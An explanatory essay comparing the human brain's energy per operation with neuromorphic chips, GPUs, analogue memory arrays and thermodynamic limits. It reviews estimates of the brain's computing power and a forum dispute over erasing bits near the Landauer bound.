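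The simulation was tested by stimulating about 20 neurons that sense sugar and comparing the few hundred that responded with those that responded in a conventional simulation. Loihi 2 ran orders of magnitude faster than the conventional hardware, and its speed advantage grew when fewer neurons were active. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) describes a simulation of a roundworm with only 302 neurons, some of which earlier simulations on the first Loihi had left out. Spiking networks can also run on chips that aren't neuromorphic. *FPGAFly* (2026) fits a fly connectome of 166,700 neurons on one FPGA, a general-purpose chip whose circuits the user can rewire.

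Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, adapted a language model with 370 million weights, each set to zero or a fixed positive or negative value. They first ran one of its 24 blocks on a single Loihi 2 chip and estimated that the whole model would use 59 millijoules per token when writing text. When they ran all 24 blocks on 24 chips, they measured 405 millijoules per token.

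Idle chips use much of that energy. While the model processes a prompt, tokens follow one another through the blocks and every chip is busy. The system then handles 6,632 tokens a second at 3.7 millijoules each, or about 25 watts. When the model generates text, each token has to pass through all the blocks before the next can start, so only one of the 24 chips is working at any time. The speed drops to 41.5 tokens a second, but the system still draws 17 watts.

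Abreu and colleagues compared these results with small language models on NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, a low-power computer. The Jetson used 719 to 1,200 millijoules per token for writing and 4.4 to 18 for reading. Loihi 2 used roughly half as much energy for writing, but its model averaged 40% on six language tests, while one of the Jetson models, with 500 million weights, averaged 51%. The Loihi figures also exclude the layers that convert tokens to numbers and back, which would occupy about seven more chips.

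### NorthPole

IBM's NorthPole does the same arithmetic as a GPU, with 8-, 4- or 2-bit numbers, and doesn't use spikes. Its memory is spread among 256 cores, and it never fetches a weight from outside the chip while it runs. *Neural inference at the frontier of energy, space, and time*, the 2023 paper that introduced the chip, reports that it classifies 25 times as many images per joule as a GPU made with a comparable 12-nanometre process. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* puts the advantage at up to five times over an H100, a GPU made with a much newer process.

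Appuswamy and colleagues divided their 3-billion-weight model among 16 NorthPole cards, which produced 28,356 tokens a second on 672 watts, or 24 millijoules per token. They report that this is 72.7 times as efficient as an H100 GPU serving a single user, the case in which the GPU reuses weights least. NorthPole was only 2.2 times as efficient as an L4 GPU serving 64 users, although it delivered each user's tokens 47 times faster. NorthPole also had the advantage of using 4-bit numbers throughout, while the GPUs had to combine 4-bit weights with 16-bit signals.

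The 672 watts cover the cards alone. DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025) measured a complete system in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*, with 84 cards in six servers running a model of 8 billion weights. It drew 10 kilowatts and produced about 9,550 tokens a second, or 1.05 J per token. Per weight, this is 16 times as much energy as in the earlier test. The servers and their fans account for a factor of about two, since the cards' power budget was only 4.2 kilowatts. Most of the rest probably comes from idle cards. The on-chip memory had room for 28 users' conversations, so at most 28 tokens were passing through about 80 cards at any moment, and about two thirds of the cards were idle.

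NorthPole's strength is keeping data close to where it is processed. Its arithmetic is not especially efficient by present standards. A full rack of 288 cards can perform 1.15 × 10^17 four-bit operations a second on an estimated 30 kilowatts, or 3.8 × 10^12 operations per joule, about a quarter of NVIDIA's figure for a whole site of Rubin GPUs.

On-chip memory also takes a lot of space. The usual kind, SRAM, needs about six transistors per bit. It uses roughly half of NorthPole's 22 billion transistors, yet each chip has only 192 megabytes for weights and intermediate results. A network of 10^15 bits would fill some 650,000 chips in 2,260 racks and draw 68 megawatts, over 200 times the power that Cannell's wires would need to move the same weights 100 times a second. Like synapses, SRAM is close to the computation, but it lacks their extreme density. The approach is in commercial use for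 smaller networks. In 2026 Bitar, Vayalapra and colleagues described the public service of the chip company Groq, which runs language models from SRAM and handles hundreds of billions of tokens a day.

### Analogue memory arrays

An analogue array goes further and computes with the memory itself. It is a grid of wires with a small resistor at each crossing, and the conductance of each resistor stores one weight. Input signals arrive as voltages on the rows. By Ohm's law, the current through each resistor is its voltage times its conductance, and the currents in a column add up on their shared wire. The current leaving column i is therefore

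I_i = G_i1 V_1 + G_i2 V_2 + G_i3 V_3 + …,

which is the sum a neuron needs. The weights never move, and thousands of multiplications happen at once.

Many arrays use phase-change memory, in which heat pulses switch a spot of material between a glassy state that conducts poorly and a crystalline state that conducts well, or set it to a level in between. *Memory Is All You Need* (2024) describes an IBM chip with 35 million of these devices, which hold up to 17 million weights. The review calls this chip NorthPole, but NorthPole is digital. Conductance cannot be negative, so each weight needs at least two devices, one to add current and one to subtract it. Stefano Ambrogio and colleagues at IBM reported in 2023 that the chip performs up to 12.4 trillion operations per joule. That is 0.16 picojoules for each multiplication and its addition, about a fiftieth of what NorthPole's cards used per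 weight. They also ran a speech-recognition network with 45 million weights on five chips, with nearly the accuracy of ordinary software.

The saving depends on accepting low precision. Noise in a current follows the same square-root rule as noise in ion channels, so each extra bit of precision takes four times as many electrons. Cannell estimates that an 8-bit analogue multiplication needs about 100,000 electrons, and that digital multipliers become more efficient at about this precision. At 0.1 eV each, 100,000 electrons need 1.6 × 10^-15 J, a hundredth of what the IBM chip uses. The circuits around the array, which convert numbers into voltages and currents back into numbers, use much of the difference.

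The other weakness of these analogue chips is scale. At least 470 of them would be needed to hold the 8-billion-weight model that NorthPole ran on 84 cards. *Memory Is All You Need* describes scaling up to large models and many chips as an unsolved problem. It also notes that steps other than multiplication need special circuits, which tie the hardware to one kind of network.

### Does any chip beat the brain?

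The table compares the energy each system uses to apply one weight to one input. For the language models, this figure is the energy per token divided by the number of weights on the chips.

| System | Task | Weights | Energy counted | Picojoules per weight applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, one user | Writing, 3-billion-weight model | 4-bit | GPU at rated power | 570 |
| L4, 64 users | Same | 4-bit | GPU at rated power | 17 |
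| NorthPole, 16 cards | Same | 4-bit | Cards | 8 |
| NorthPole, 84 cards | Writing, 8-billion-weight model | 4-bit | Cards and servers | 130 |
| Loihi 2, 24 chips | Reading, 370-million-weight model | 8-bit | Loihi system | 12 |
| Loihi 2, 24 chips | Writing, same model | 8-bit | Loihi system | 1,300 |
| Hala Point | None (stated maxima) | 8-bit | Whole system | 7 |
| Phase-change chip | Best reported rate | Analogue | Chip | 0.16 |
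| Human cortex | Synaptic events | About 5 bits | Spikes and their effects | 0.011 |
| Human cortex | Synaptic events | About 5 bits | All glucose used | 0.17 |

The two rows for the cortex both come from Lennie's budget. The lower value counts only the ATP that spikes and synapses use, so it suits a comparison with a bare chip. The higher value is all the energy in the cortex's glucose divided by the same number of events, which suits a comparison with a whole computer. The higher value could be from 0.03 to 1.4 picojoules, because Lennie's estimate of the firing rate is so uncertain.

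On a like-for-like basis, all of these chips use more energy per event than the cortex. NorthPole's complete system uses several hundred times as much, and the phase-change chip uses about 15 times as much as the spikes and synapses alone. A conventional GPU comes closest. At its peak rate, a site full of Rubin GPUs uses about 0.14 picojoules per multiplication and addition, slightly less than the middle estimate for the whole cortex. This requires using each weight about 900 times per fetch. Processing a single stream of input, as the brain does, would require fetching each 4-bit weight afresh, and the memory alone would then use about 20 picojoules.

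Even if a brain and a chip used the same energy per event, that would not mean they did equal work. A synaptic event can change the strength of the synapse, and its effect depends on what arrived a few milliseconds earlier and on which branch of the dendrite. In the simulated fly, every connection has a fixed weight and the same delay, and all the neurons follow the same pair of equations. NorthPole does not learn while it runs, and DeBole and colleagues needed up to two weeks on eight H100s to adapt their model to the chip's number format. The comparison can also favor the brain, since an event counts even when the synapse releases no neurotransmitter, while a chip completes every multiplication it starts. Estimates of how many arithmetic operations a synaptic event is worth vary widely.

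### Whether the material matters

All the chips above copy the electrical side of the brain and leave out its chemistry. In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, the philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta (2026) argues that they therefore cannot match the brain. She calls a system practically medium independent if a formal description accounts for everything the system is known to do, and people can implement that description in a fundamentally different material with the resources they can realistically get. She thinks a brain would not meet these conditions, although a laptop does.

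Chirimuuta bases this argument on economy. An arm that signals only "up" or "down" conveys one bit. If an observer can tell 16 angles apart, the same arm conveys four bits, but the code then depends on how arms move and would not transfer easily to a flag or a candle. A digital computer ignores nearly all the physical properties of its parts and has to use energy, for example on fans, to stop them from interfering. Chirimuuta argues that brains could not have evolved with such waste, so they must use whatever cells could already do, including the low-energy local chemical reactions that carry much of the brain's signalling. A description without these reactions would miss some of the brain's abilities, but simulating them would take impossible amounts of energy. She concludes that human-like general intelligence is not feasible on digital hardware and may require living cells, though she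 allows that machines could have a different kind of intelligence.

Other philosophers think the brain's functions can be copied in other media. Gualtiero Piccinini and Neal Anderson point out that artificial neural networks reproduce some of what the visual system does, which suggests the computation can be separated from the tissue. Zoe Drayson argues that materials affect how a system computes but not what it computes. Chirimuuta replies that this holds only in principle, and that a copy would be useless if it needed a data centre the size of Asia.

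Her argument makes it likely that brains exploit their chemistry, but other materials might still do the same job by exploiting their own properties. The phase-change array, for example, uses the physics of currents to compute sums, and it uses far less energy than digital logic that has to fetch its numbers. Brains evolved when cells were the only material available, so the fact that they are made of cells is little evidence of how well silicon or glass would do.

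The dispute therefore depends on how much of the brain's chemistry is needed for thinking. The fly model that Wang and colleagues ran includes no chemistry, yet it predicted some of the fly's behaviour from the connectome alone. Chirimuuta herself cites a study in which a very simple model of mouse visual cortex did surprisingly well compared with a detailed one. But neither model learns, and the chemistry of synapses probably matters most for learning. She also acknowledges that the resources needed to simulate that chemistry for even one circuit still need to be estimated. The estimate matters because a copy a thousand times less efficient than a brain would run on 20 kilowatts, less than one rack of NorthPole cards uses, whereas a copy a billion times less efficient would need 20 gigawatts, the output of about twenty large power stations.

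## How the choice of operation changes the brain's efficiency

A copy of the brain might need 20 kilowatts or 20 gigawatts, depending on how much computation the brain does, which nobody can measure directly. A processor has a clock and a fixed list of instructions, so its maker can state how many operations it performs each second. A neuron has neither, so researchers must first decide what counts as one operation. Their estimates for the brain, which uses 20 watts, range from 10 operations a second to more than 10^21.

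### A computing budget that would match a brain

In 2020 Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published a report by Joseph Carlsmith on how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to match the human brain at any cognitive task. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimating this number. He thinks 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, given the right software, and that there is less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10^21.

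Carlsmith gives most weight to what he calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the arithmetic needed to model the brain's signalling cell by cell. A process inside a neuron affects the brain's performance only if it changes the signals the neuron sends, so a model has to reproduce those signals and can leave out the rest. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and 0.1 to 1 spikes per neuron each second, the brain handles 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events a second. Lennie's energy budget for the cortex allows about 5 × 10^13, which is within this range. The simplest models use one FLOP per event, to add its effect to a running total. Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case real synapses do something more complicated, so his estimate is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

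The model must also compute when each neuron fires. Carlsmith allows 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s per neuron for this, so 10^11 neurons again need 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The top of that range would be enough to run equations that track each neuron's ion channels, which he expects many computational neuroscientists to consider unnecessary.

He thinks learning plausibly fits within the same range, though he calls it a significant source of uncertainty. Other kinds of signalling, such as chemical signals that bypass synapses, are mostly slower, less precisely aimed or rarer than spikes, and he doubts they would add much. Chirimuuta would dispute this, because she expects the brain's chemistry to be far harder to simulate than its spikes.

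The range could also be too high, because counting a machine's parts can greatly overstate what it computes. If a tenth of an H100's transistors switch in each cycle, the chip switches roughly 15,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation. Counting each switch as one FLOP would therefore overestimate its speed about 15,000-fold. Noise and redundancy among neurons could cause a similar error for the brain.

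Carlsmith asks how much computation would be enough to replace the brain, which is a different question from how much computation the brain does. If a programmer found a way to do the same tasks with a tenth of the arithmetic, Carlsmith's estimate would fall tenfold and the brain would seem only a tenth as efficient, even though nothing in it had changed.

### Scaling up from one part, or from the traffic

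The functional method scales up from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, estimated that detecting edges and motion, as the retina does, takes 10^9 calculations a second. Deep neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully use perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times as large as the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up by that range gives 10^12 to 10^15 calculations a second from Moravec's figure and 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP/s from the neural networks.

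A second version uses image recognition. A network called EfficientNet-B2 classifies an image with about 10^9 FLOP, and people can recognise about ten images a second, so matching that speed takes 10^10 FLOP/s. Carlsmith guesses that human-level recognition would take 100 times as much, and that recognition uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, or 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain's. This gives 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The result depends mostly on these two guesses, which he describes as "very made-up", and other guesses give results as low as 10^13 or as high as 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

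The communication method estimates the brain's computing power by comparing how much information brains and computers can move. Paul Christiano, an adviser to Open Philanthropy, judged the brain's capacity to move information to be no better than that of a V100, a GPU that performs up to about 10^14 FLOP/s. If the brain's arithmetic is in proportion to its communication, it needs no more than about 10^14 FLOP/s. The research group AI Impacts counted synaptic events as steps through a network and put the brain at 2 × 10^13 to 6 × 10^14 steps a second. Eight leading supercomputers performed 500 to 600 FLOP per step, and applying that ratio to the brain gives 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s. The ratio reflects how engineers balance arithmetic against wiring in supercomputers, and the method does not test its assumption that evolution struck the same balance in brains.

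### From erased bits to arithmetic

Carlsmith's limit method uses the ceiling set by the Landauer bound. If a computer erased one bit per FLOP, it could perform at most about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s on 20 watts. If each FLOP erased 8 bits, the limit would be about 10^21 FLOP/s, and with the multipliers in current chips it would be about 10^19.

These figures do not limit the computing power needed to match a brain, because the Landauer bound applies to erasing bits, and a device could do a great deal of computation between erasures. To set a limit, the method must also assume that a computer can replace whatever the brain does per erased bit with about one FLOP or less. Carlsmith asked several physicists and computing specialists about this assumption.

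In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020* (2020), Jess Riedel, a physicist at NTT Research, accepts the premise because useful computation usually throws away most of its input. When a rock flies towards someone's head, trillions of photons carry its position and speed to the eye, and the brain has to reduce them to a choice between dodging left and right. Riedel's view depends on a digital computer being able to simulate the brain's computation without much overhead, and he would be shocked if it couldn't.

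Jared Kaplan, then a physicist at Johns Hopkins University, argues in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Jared Kaplan, January 23, 2020* (2020) that a brain that did many complicated operations per erasure would be close to thermodynamically reversible. He thinks large, warm systems are nowhere near this. Neurons make their signals much larger than the noise and rely on diffusion, and both produce waste heat.

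Kaplan's argument is the stronger of the two because it works even if the brain erases very little. The ceiling still holds if every operation uses at least k_B T ln 2 for some other reason. Carlsmith also finds arguments about the brain's hardware more convincing than arguments about its algorithms, and notes that the hardware arguments hardly depend on Landauer's principle.

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank, January 22, 2020* (2020), Frank suggests that chemical reactions close to equilibrium, or the slow changes involved in learning, might do useful work using less than k_B T of energy per step. A count based on the Landauer bound would miss them. He knows of no evidence that such processes matter to thought and none that rules them out, but he expects their effect on the total to be small. He sees no sign in biology of the kind of reversible computing that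 engineers are trying to build.

David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute thinks a rigorous version of the calculation would take a large research project. Landauer's formula gives the heat for a drop in entropy during one step, but a brain constantly takes in new information, runs many computations at once and keeps roughly the same entropy. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert, January 24, 2020* (2020), he nevertheless accepts the figure of about 10^22 erasures a second as a rough upper bound. He also sees a problem with converting erasures to FLOP, because the brain can carry out some operations directly through its biochemistry, and a silicon computer might need many operations to imitate one of them.

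Wolpert and Riedel disagree about reversible computing. Wolpert argues that it saves no energy in a reusable machine, because resetting the machine means erasing all its intermediate results. Riedel answers this kind of objection by noting that the input and output of most interesting computations are tiny compared with the intermediate results. Bennett's method supports Riedel, since it leaves only the old input and answer to erase. At the bound, erasing a billion bits of input a second would take 3 picowatts. If Wolpert were right, the limit method would be safer, because no brain could then avoid the bound by computing reversibly.

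All four would be surprised if the brain came close to the limit, or at least see no sign that it does. Kaplan compares the method to using the world's population as an upper limit on the number of fraudulent votes in an American presidential election. Wolpert notes that the ribosome, the molecular machine that builds proteins, comes within about a factor of 100 of the Landauer bound, but he expects neurons to be much less efficient. The maximum computation possible with 20 watts is therefore a poor estimate of how much the brain actually does.

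### Ten bits a second

As *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister surveyed tasks that involve typing, movement, perception and memory, and found that people manage about 10 bits a second in nearly all of them. They count only variations that change the outcome of the task as information, such as pressing a different key when typing.

Even this rate depends on the choice of unit. A fast typist produces about ten characters a second, and a character of ordinary English carries roughly 1 bit, because most letters are easy to guess from the preceding text. If the typist copied random letters at the same speed, each would carry nearly 5 bits. Speech shows a similar gap. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) cites estimates of 39 bits a second for the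 sounds of speech and 13 for its words.

Zheng and Meister contrast the 10 bits a second with the rate at which the senses take in information. The six million cones of one eye supply about 270 bits a second each, or 1.6 × 10^9 bits a second in total, according to *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons, and cell fate in fibroblasts*. That is about 10^8 times the 10 bits a second, and most of the brain's work takes place between this input and the slower output.

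At 10 bits a second, the brain uses 2 joules per bit, enough to lift an apple by a metre. It seems this wasteful because the measure counts only the outcome and leaves out work such as recognising the page, staying upright and keeping idle neurons charged. The L4 GPU that wrote text for one user at 0.67 J per token used about 0.2 J per bit, if a token carries 3 bits. That is about a ninth of the brain's energy per bit, but this does not show that a model with 3 billion weights thinks nine times as efficiently as a person.

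### A neuron as a deep network

David Beniaguev and colleagues trained a deep neural network to reproduce how a detailed computer model of a cortical neuron turns its inputs into spikes. Carlsmith notes that their result could suggest the whole brain needs about 10^21 FLOP/s. That is 10^10 FLOP/s per neuron, and 10,000 times the top of his main range.

The figure measures how much arithmetic this network uses to imitate a neuron. A neuron produces its result through currents that add up by themselves, while the network calculates it with a long series of multiplications. A smaller network might imitate the neuron equally well, and the brain's performance may not depend on every detail that this network reproduces.

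The Landauer bound is another reason not to treat 10^21 as the number of operations that the brain itself performs. If each operation erased 8 bits, the brain would need at least 24 watts for erasure alone, which is more than its total power use. The estimate may still be useful to someone who plans to simulate neurons this way, but it can't be used to measure the brain's efficiency.

### Estimates that assume the limit

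Some calculations place the brain at the thermodynamic limit because they assume it operates there. *Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (Georgiev, Kolev and colleagues, 2020) estimates from glucose use that the human cortex has 4.4 watts available as ATP. Subtracting the energy for resting potentials and glial cells leaves 3.663 watts for spikes and synapses. Dividing this by the Landauer bound gives 1.2 × 10^21 elementary operations a second.

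The division assumes that every operation uses exactly the Landauer bound, k_B T ln 2, so the efficiency has to come out at 100%. Georgiev and colleagues suggest a physical candidate for the operation. Ion channels have voltage sensors with about six positively charged sites each, and a proton tunnelling from one site to the next could be a single logical step. One ion crossing the membrane at 110 millivolts uses about six times the Landauer bound, which seems to match the six sites.

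Georgiev and colleagues' own numbers make this unlikely. They need 7.8 billion steps per spike. A channel has four sensors, so even with six steps in each, more than 300 million channels would have to open. They calculate that about 600 million sodium ions enter the neuron during a spike, which would be about two per channel, but a typical open channel lets through thousands in a millisecond. They also assign all the energy to pumping ions, recycling transmitter and similar work, so the same energy cannot also drive the tunnelling.

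*Life's Energy and Information* describes a calculation that applies the same reasoning to all life on Earth. Gorshkov divided the power of photosynthesis by about k_B T per bit and estimated that life processes 10^35 bits a second. That exceeds the computing capacity of civilisation by some fifteen orders of magnitude, but only because the calculation assumes that living things process information with the highest possible efficiency.

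Ma and Guo (2025), in *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain*, reach the limit by a longer route. They propose that small groups of neurons store information in repeating patterns of spikes, and they count how many patterns a brain could tell apart. Their upper estimate of its memory is 7.48 × 10^18 bytes, thousands of times the earlier figures they cite. They assume that the brain handles all of this memory every 50 milliseconds and that each operation involves three 64-bit numbers, two inputs and one output. The result is

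(6 × 10^19 bits) ÷ (3 × 64 bits × 0.05 s) ≈ 6.24 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

Ma and Guo then assume that each operation erases 128 bits. At body temperature this requires at least 2.37 watts, and they estimate that the brain uses about 3 watts for computing and communication. The brain would then use 1.26 times the minimum, an efficiency of 79%, which they take as support for their theory.

The memory estimate cannot support this conclusion because it assumes that neurons can distinguish times as short as the Planck time, 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds, which physicists regard as the shortest meaningful interval. A spike timed that precisely within one millisecond would carry 134 bits, but in Faisal and Laughlin's simulation of a thin, noisy axon, a spike carried at most about 3.5 bits.

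The choice of 64-bit numbers has no effect on the final ratio, because the precision cancels out when one multiplies operations by erased bits. The ratio still depends on the assumption that the brain erases two thirds of its memory twenty times a second, a rate at which it could not keep a memory for even a second. Ma and Guo also give a conservative memory estimate of 8.24 × 10^15 bytes. Using that estimate in the same formula lowers the minimum power to 2.6 milliwatts, and the brain uses over 1,100 times as much.

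### The same 20 watts under each count

The table gives the brain's energy use per operation as a multiple of the Landauer bound at body temperature. The energy per operation is 20 watts divided by each estimate of operations per second. Each listed operation counts as one step, however many bits it might erase.

| What counts as an operation | Operations per second | Joules per operation at 20 W | Multiple of the Landauer bound |
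|---|---|---|---|
| Bit of behaviour (Zheng and Meister) | 10 | 2 | 6.7 × 10^20 |
| Bit from the cones of one eye | 1.6 × 10^9 | 1.3 × 10^-8 | 4.2 × 10^12 |
| FLOP, low end of Carlsmith's mechanistic range | 10^13 | 2 × 10^-12 | 6.7 × 10^8 |
| FLOP, Carlsmith's central judgement | 10^15 | 2 × 10^-14 | 6.7 × 10^6 |
| FLOP, high end of the mechanistic range | 10^17 | 2 × 10^-16 | 67,000 |
| FLOP, Ma and Guo | 6.24 × 10^18 | 3.2 × 10^-18 | 1,080 |
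| FLOP, neurons as deep networks (Beniaguev and colleagues) | 10^21 | 2 × 10^-20 | 6.7 |
| Elementary operation (Georgiev and colleagues) | 1.2 × 10^21 | 1.7 × 10^-20 | 5.6 |
| Bit erased at the bound | 6.7 × 10^21 | 3.0 × 10^-21 | 1 |

The brain's efficiency varies by a factor of more than 10^20 between the first row and the last, and by 10^8 among the estimates in FLOP alone. Carlsmith's rows are the most informative of these because they start from measured numbers of synapses and spikes. But they estimate how much computation a replacement for the brain would need, in a computer's units, so a brain that uses 6.7 million times the bound per FLOP is not necessarily wasting energy by that factor.

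The multiples also depend on how much of the brain's power is counted as computation. Ma and Guo's estimate is 1,080 times the bound if all 20 watts are counted and each FLOP erases one bit. It falls to 8.4 times if each FLOP erases 128 bits, and to 1.26 times if, in addition, only 3 watts are counted. Counting only the 0.1 watts that Levy and Calvert assign to computation would lower every multiple in the table 200-fold. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain would then be about 34,000 times above the bound instead of 6.7 million.

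### When a chip would be more efficient

Whether silicon could surpass the brain's efficiency depends just as heavily on how we count the brain's operations. Ho and colleagues estimated that conventional CMOS could at best perform about 4.7 × 10^15 FP4 operations per joule. If the brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts, it achieves 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule, and the best possible CMOS chip would be 94 times as efficient. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the two would be about equal. The next table adds NVIDIA's Rubin GPUs, which perform 1.4 × 10^13 dense FP4 operations per joule when the whole site's energy use is included. A ratio below 1 means the brain is more efficient.

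| FLOP/s to match the brain | CMOS limit ÷ brain | Rubin site ÷ brain | Power at the CMOS limit | Power at a Rubin site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 9,400 | 28 | 0.002 W | 0.7 W |
| 10^15 | 94 | 0.28 | 0.2 W | 71 W |
| 10^17 | 0.94 | 0.003 | 21 W | 7,100 W |

By Carlsmith's central estimate, the brain is now less than four times as efficient as a large site of Rubin GPUs. Such a site is already more efficient than the brain at the low end of his range. At the high end, the brain is still more than 300 times as efficient, and CMOS may never do better than match it.

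The factor of 94 is uncertain. One standard deviation in Ho and colleagues' estimate covers ratios from 18 to 480. The factor also assumes that 4-bit arithmetic is good enough. If the model needed 16-bit numbers, the CMOS limit would be only about six times as efficient as a brain performing 10^15 FLOP/s, and a brain performing 10^17 FLOP/s would be 17 times as efficient as the limit.

Both tables favour the chip because they leave out the energy needed to move data. On Cannell's figures, fetching the weights of a brain-sized network would take 300 kilowatts, thousands of times the 71 watts in the table. Carlsmith warns that matching the brain takes memory and memory bandwidth as well as FLOP/s. A ratio based only on arithmetic therefore applies only to a chip that has enough memory and bandwidth and uses little energy to move data.

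### Bits per joule with a stated boundary

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, propose to stop counting internal operations and to measure what a system learns and what it can control, in bits per joule. Their first measure covers learning. Let Z stand for the unknown facts about an environment, and W for the state of the system's memory. The system's efficiency is

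η = I(W_after; Z | W_before) ÷ E,

where E is the energy it used. The term I(…) is the number of bits about Z that the memory holds after learning and did not hold before. A robot that learns which of eight equally likely mazes it is in gains log₂ 8 = 3 bits. If it used 6 joules, its efficiency is 0.5 bits per joule.

The second measure covers control. It is based on empowerment, the largest amount of information that a system's actions can carry into its own later observations. A robot that can reliably steer itself into any of eight distinguishable positions has an empowerment of 3 bits, and one whose actions don't affect its later observations has none. Dividing empowerment by the expected energy of the actions gives bits per joule. The two measures can differ greatly for the same machine, since a camera may collect a lot of information without controlling anything.

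Neither number means much unless the researcher states which energy it includes. Takahashi and Hayashi show this with a system that receives n blank memory bits from outside and reversibly copies n bits about its environment into them, producing almost no heat. The system appears to learn an unlimited number of bits per joule because the calculation leaves out the energy used to blank the memory outside the system. If the system has to blank and reuse its own memory, the Landauer bound limits it to learning about 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule of heat at room temperature.

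They therefore ask researchers to report, with each result, which parts of the system the energy figure covers and how much of that energy the system would use while idle. A report should also give the precision of the measurements, the length of the test, any memory resets, the speed in bits per second and the method used to estimate the information.

The brain's measured efficiency depends heavily on whether idle energy is counted. A person who produces 10 bits a second on 20 watts achieves 0.5 bits per joule. A demanding task raises the brain's energy use only about 5% above rest, or 1 watt, and counting only that increase gives 10 bits per joule. Comparing the second figure with one based on a GPU's total power would make the brain look 20 times better than a consistent comparison would. Stating what each power figure includes would also have made clear the difference between Ma and Guo's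 3 watts and the brain's 20.

As an example, Takahashi and Hayashi compare two language models trained on the same data, Pythia 410M and Pythia 1B. The larger model uses 2.98 bits to encode each token of a test and the smaller one uses 3.44, a saving of about 4.5 × 10^8 bits over a billion tokens. Training took an estimated 7.3 × 10^9 J for the larger model and 2.9 × 10^9 J for the smaller one, so the larger model saves about 0.1 bits for each extra joule of training. That seems to be more than 10^21 times below the Landauer limit for learning.

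The choice of a billion tokens is arbitrary, however. Over a trillion tokens, the same two models would save a thousand times as many bits for the same training energy, giving 100 bits per joule. The example counts the same knowledge each time it helps, so it does not measure how many new bits the model holds. Takahashi and Hayashi acknowledge that the figure depends on convention, and they recommend this kind of estimate only where nobody can specify Z.

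A maze has a known number of layouts, but there is no agreed list of the facts a human brain might learn in a year. The proposal could still allow narrower comparisons, such as how much energy a person and a robot each use to learn the same maze, provided both reports draw the boundary in the same place. Nobody has yet published such a comparison under the proposal's rules.

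## The dispute over whether the brain is near the physical limit

Jacob Cannell and Eliezer Yudkowsky both compared the brain's energy use with the thermodynamic limit, and their estimates differ by a factor of about 50,000. *Brain Efficiency*, by Cannell, concludes that the brain probably uses at most about ten times the minimum energy for a computer of its size. Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, wrote in late 2021 that the brain uses half a million times the thermodynamic limit for its temperature. His reason was that a neuron has to pump thousands of ions in and out of each stretch of axon and dendrite before it can fire again. Cannell quotes Yudkowsky's estimate in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) and rounds it to six orders of magnitude.

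Cannell's essay covers only conventional irreversible machines, the kind that people know how to build, but he often left out this restriction when he summarised the essay. His critics, most of them writing on the forum LessWrong in 2023, responded to the claim without the restriction. Several of their objections are correct if the claim covers every machine that physics allows, but not if it covers only conventional irreversible ones.

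### The energy of a reliable bit

A bit with an energy of 0.02 eV, close to the Landauer bound, is wrong almost half the time, and at 0.1 eV it is still wrong about 1% of the time. Cannell therefore takes 1 eV as the energy of a reliable bit, over 50 times the bound.

He gives the chance of an error at 1 eV as 10^-25. At that rate, a GPU with 10^10 transistors, half of them switching a billion times a second, would make about two errors a month. But the chance of an error, exp(−E/k_B T), is 1.6 × 10^-17 at 300 K, so the GPU would make about 80 errors a second. An error rate of 10^-25 requires 1.5 eV. The correction slightly helps Cannell's case because it raises the energy needed for reliable bits.

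The pseudonymous writer DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) that 1 eV is a barrier energy, which a machine does not have to lose. Cannell had cited a paper by Michael Frank for the 1 eV figure. In the section Cannell used, Frank temporarily assumes that a device loses all of a bit's energy when it erases the bit, but in the next section he explains that a device can recover part of that energy.

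Cannell correctly answered that brains and all conventional computers do lose the whole energy. He also made the stronger claim that erasing a bit with k_B T ln 2 of energy either takes infinitely long or fails half the time.

DaemonicSigil tested the stronger claim with a simulation in *Time and energy costs to erase a bit* (2023). A particle hops at random between a few states, and the program raises and lowers the energy of each state on a fixed schedule. In the main test, four states lie in a row. The outer two store the bit, and the middle two start at a high energy and form a barrier between them. The program gradually moves the particle into the middle pair, where it can cross freely, and then slowly raises the energy of one of the two until the particle settles in the other. The table gives the energy for an error rate of 10^-15, with time in units of τ, the shortest average time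 between hops.

| Procedure | Average energy | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing a bit that has no wall | 0.79 k_B T | 139 τ |
| Forcing the particle over a fixed wall | about 20 k_B T | – |
| Removing the wall gradually, then erasing | 0.81 k_B T | about 1,200 τ |

Cannell objected that an average could hide failures, and that moving a wall itself changes a bit, which would need its own 40 k_B T. DaemonicSigil replied that only the energy is an average, while the error rate applies to every erasure. The wall also moves the same way whatever the bit holds, so its motion leaves no record to erase. A spinning wheel with charges fixed to its rim could raise and lower the states while keeping most of its energy.

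The bead experiment by Jun and colleagues supports DaemonicSigil's position, because erasing the bit took only about a twentieth of the barrier energy. However, the measured work did not include the energy used by the equipment that shaped the barrier, which matters for a practical machine.

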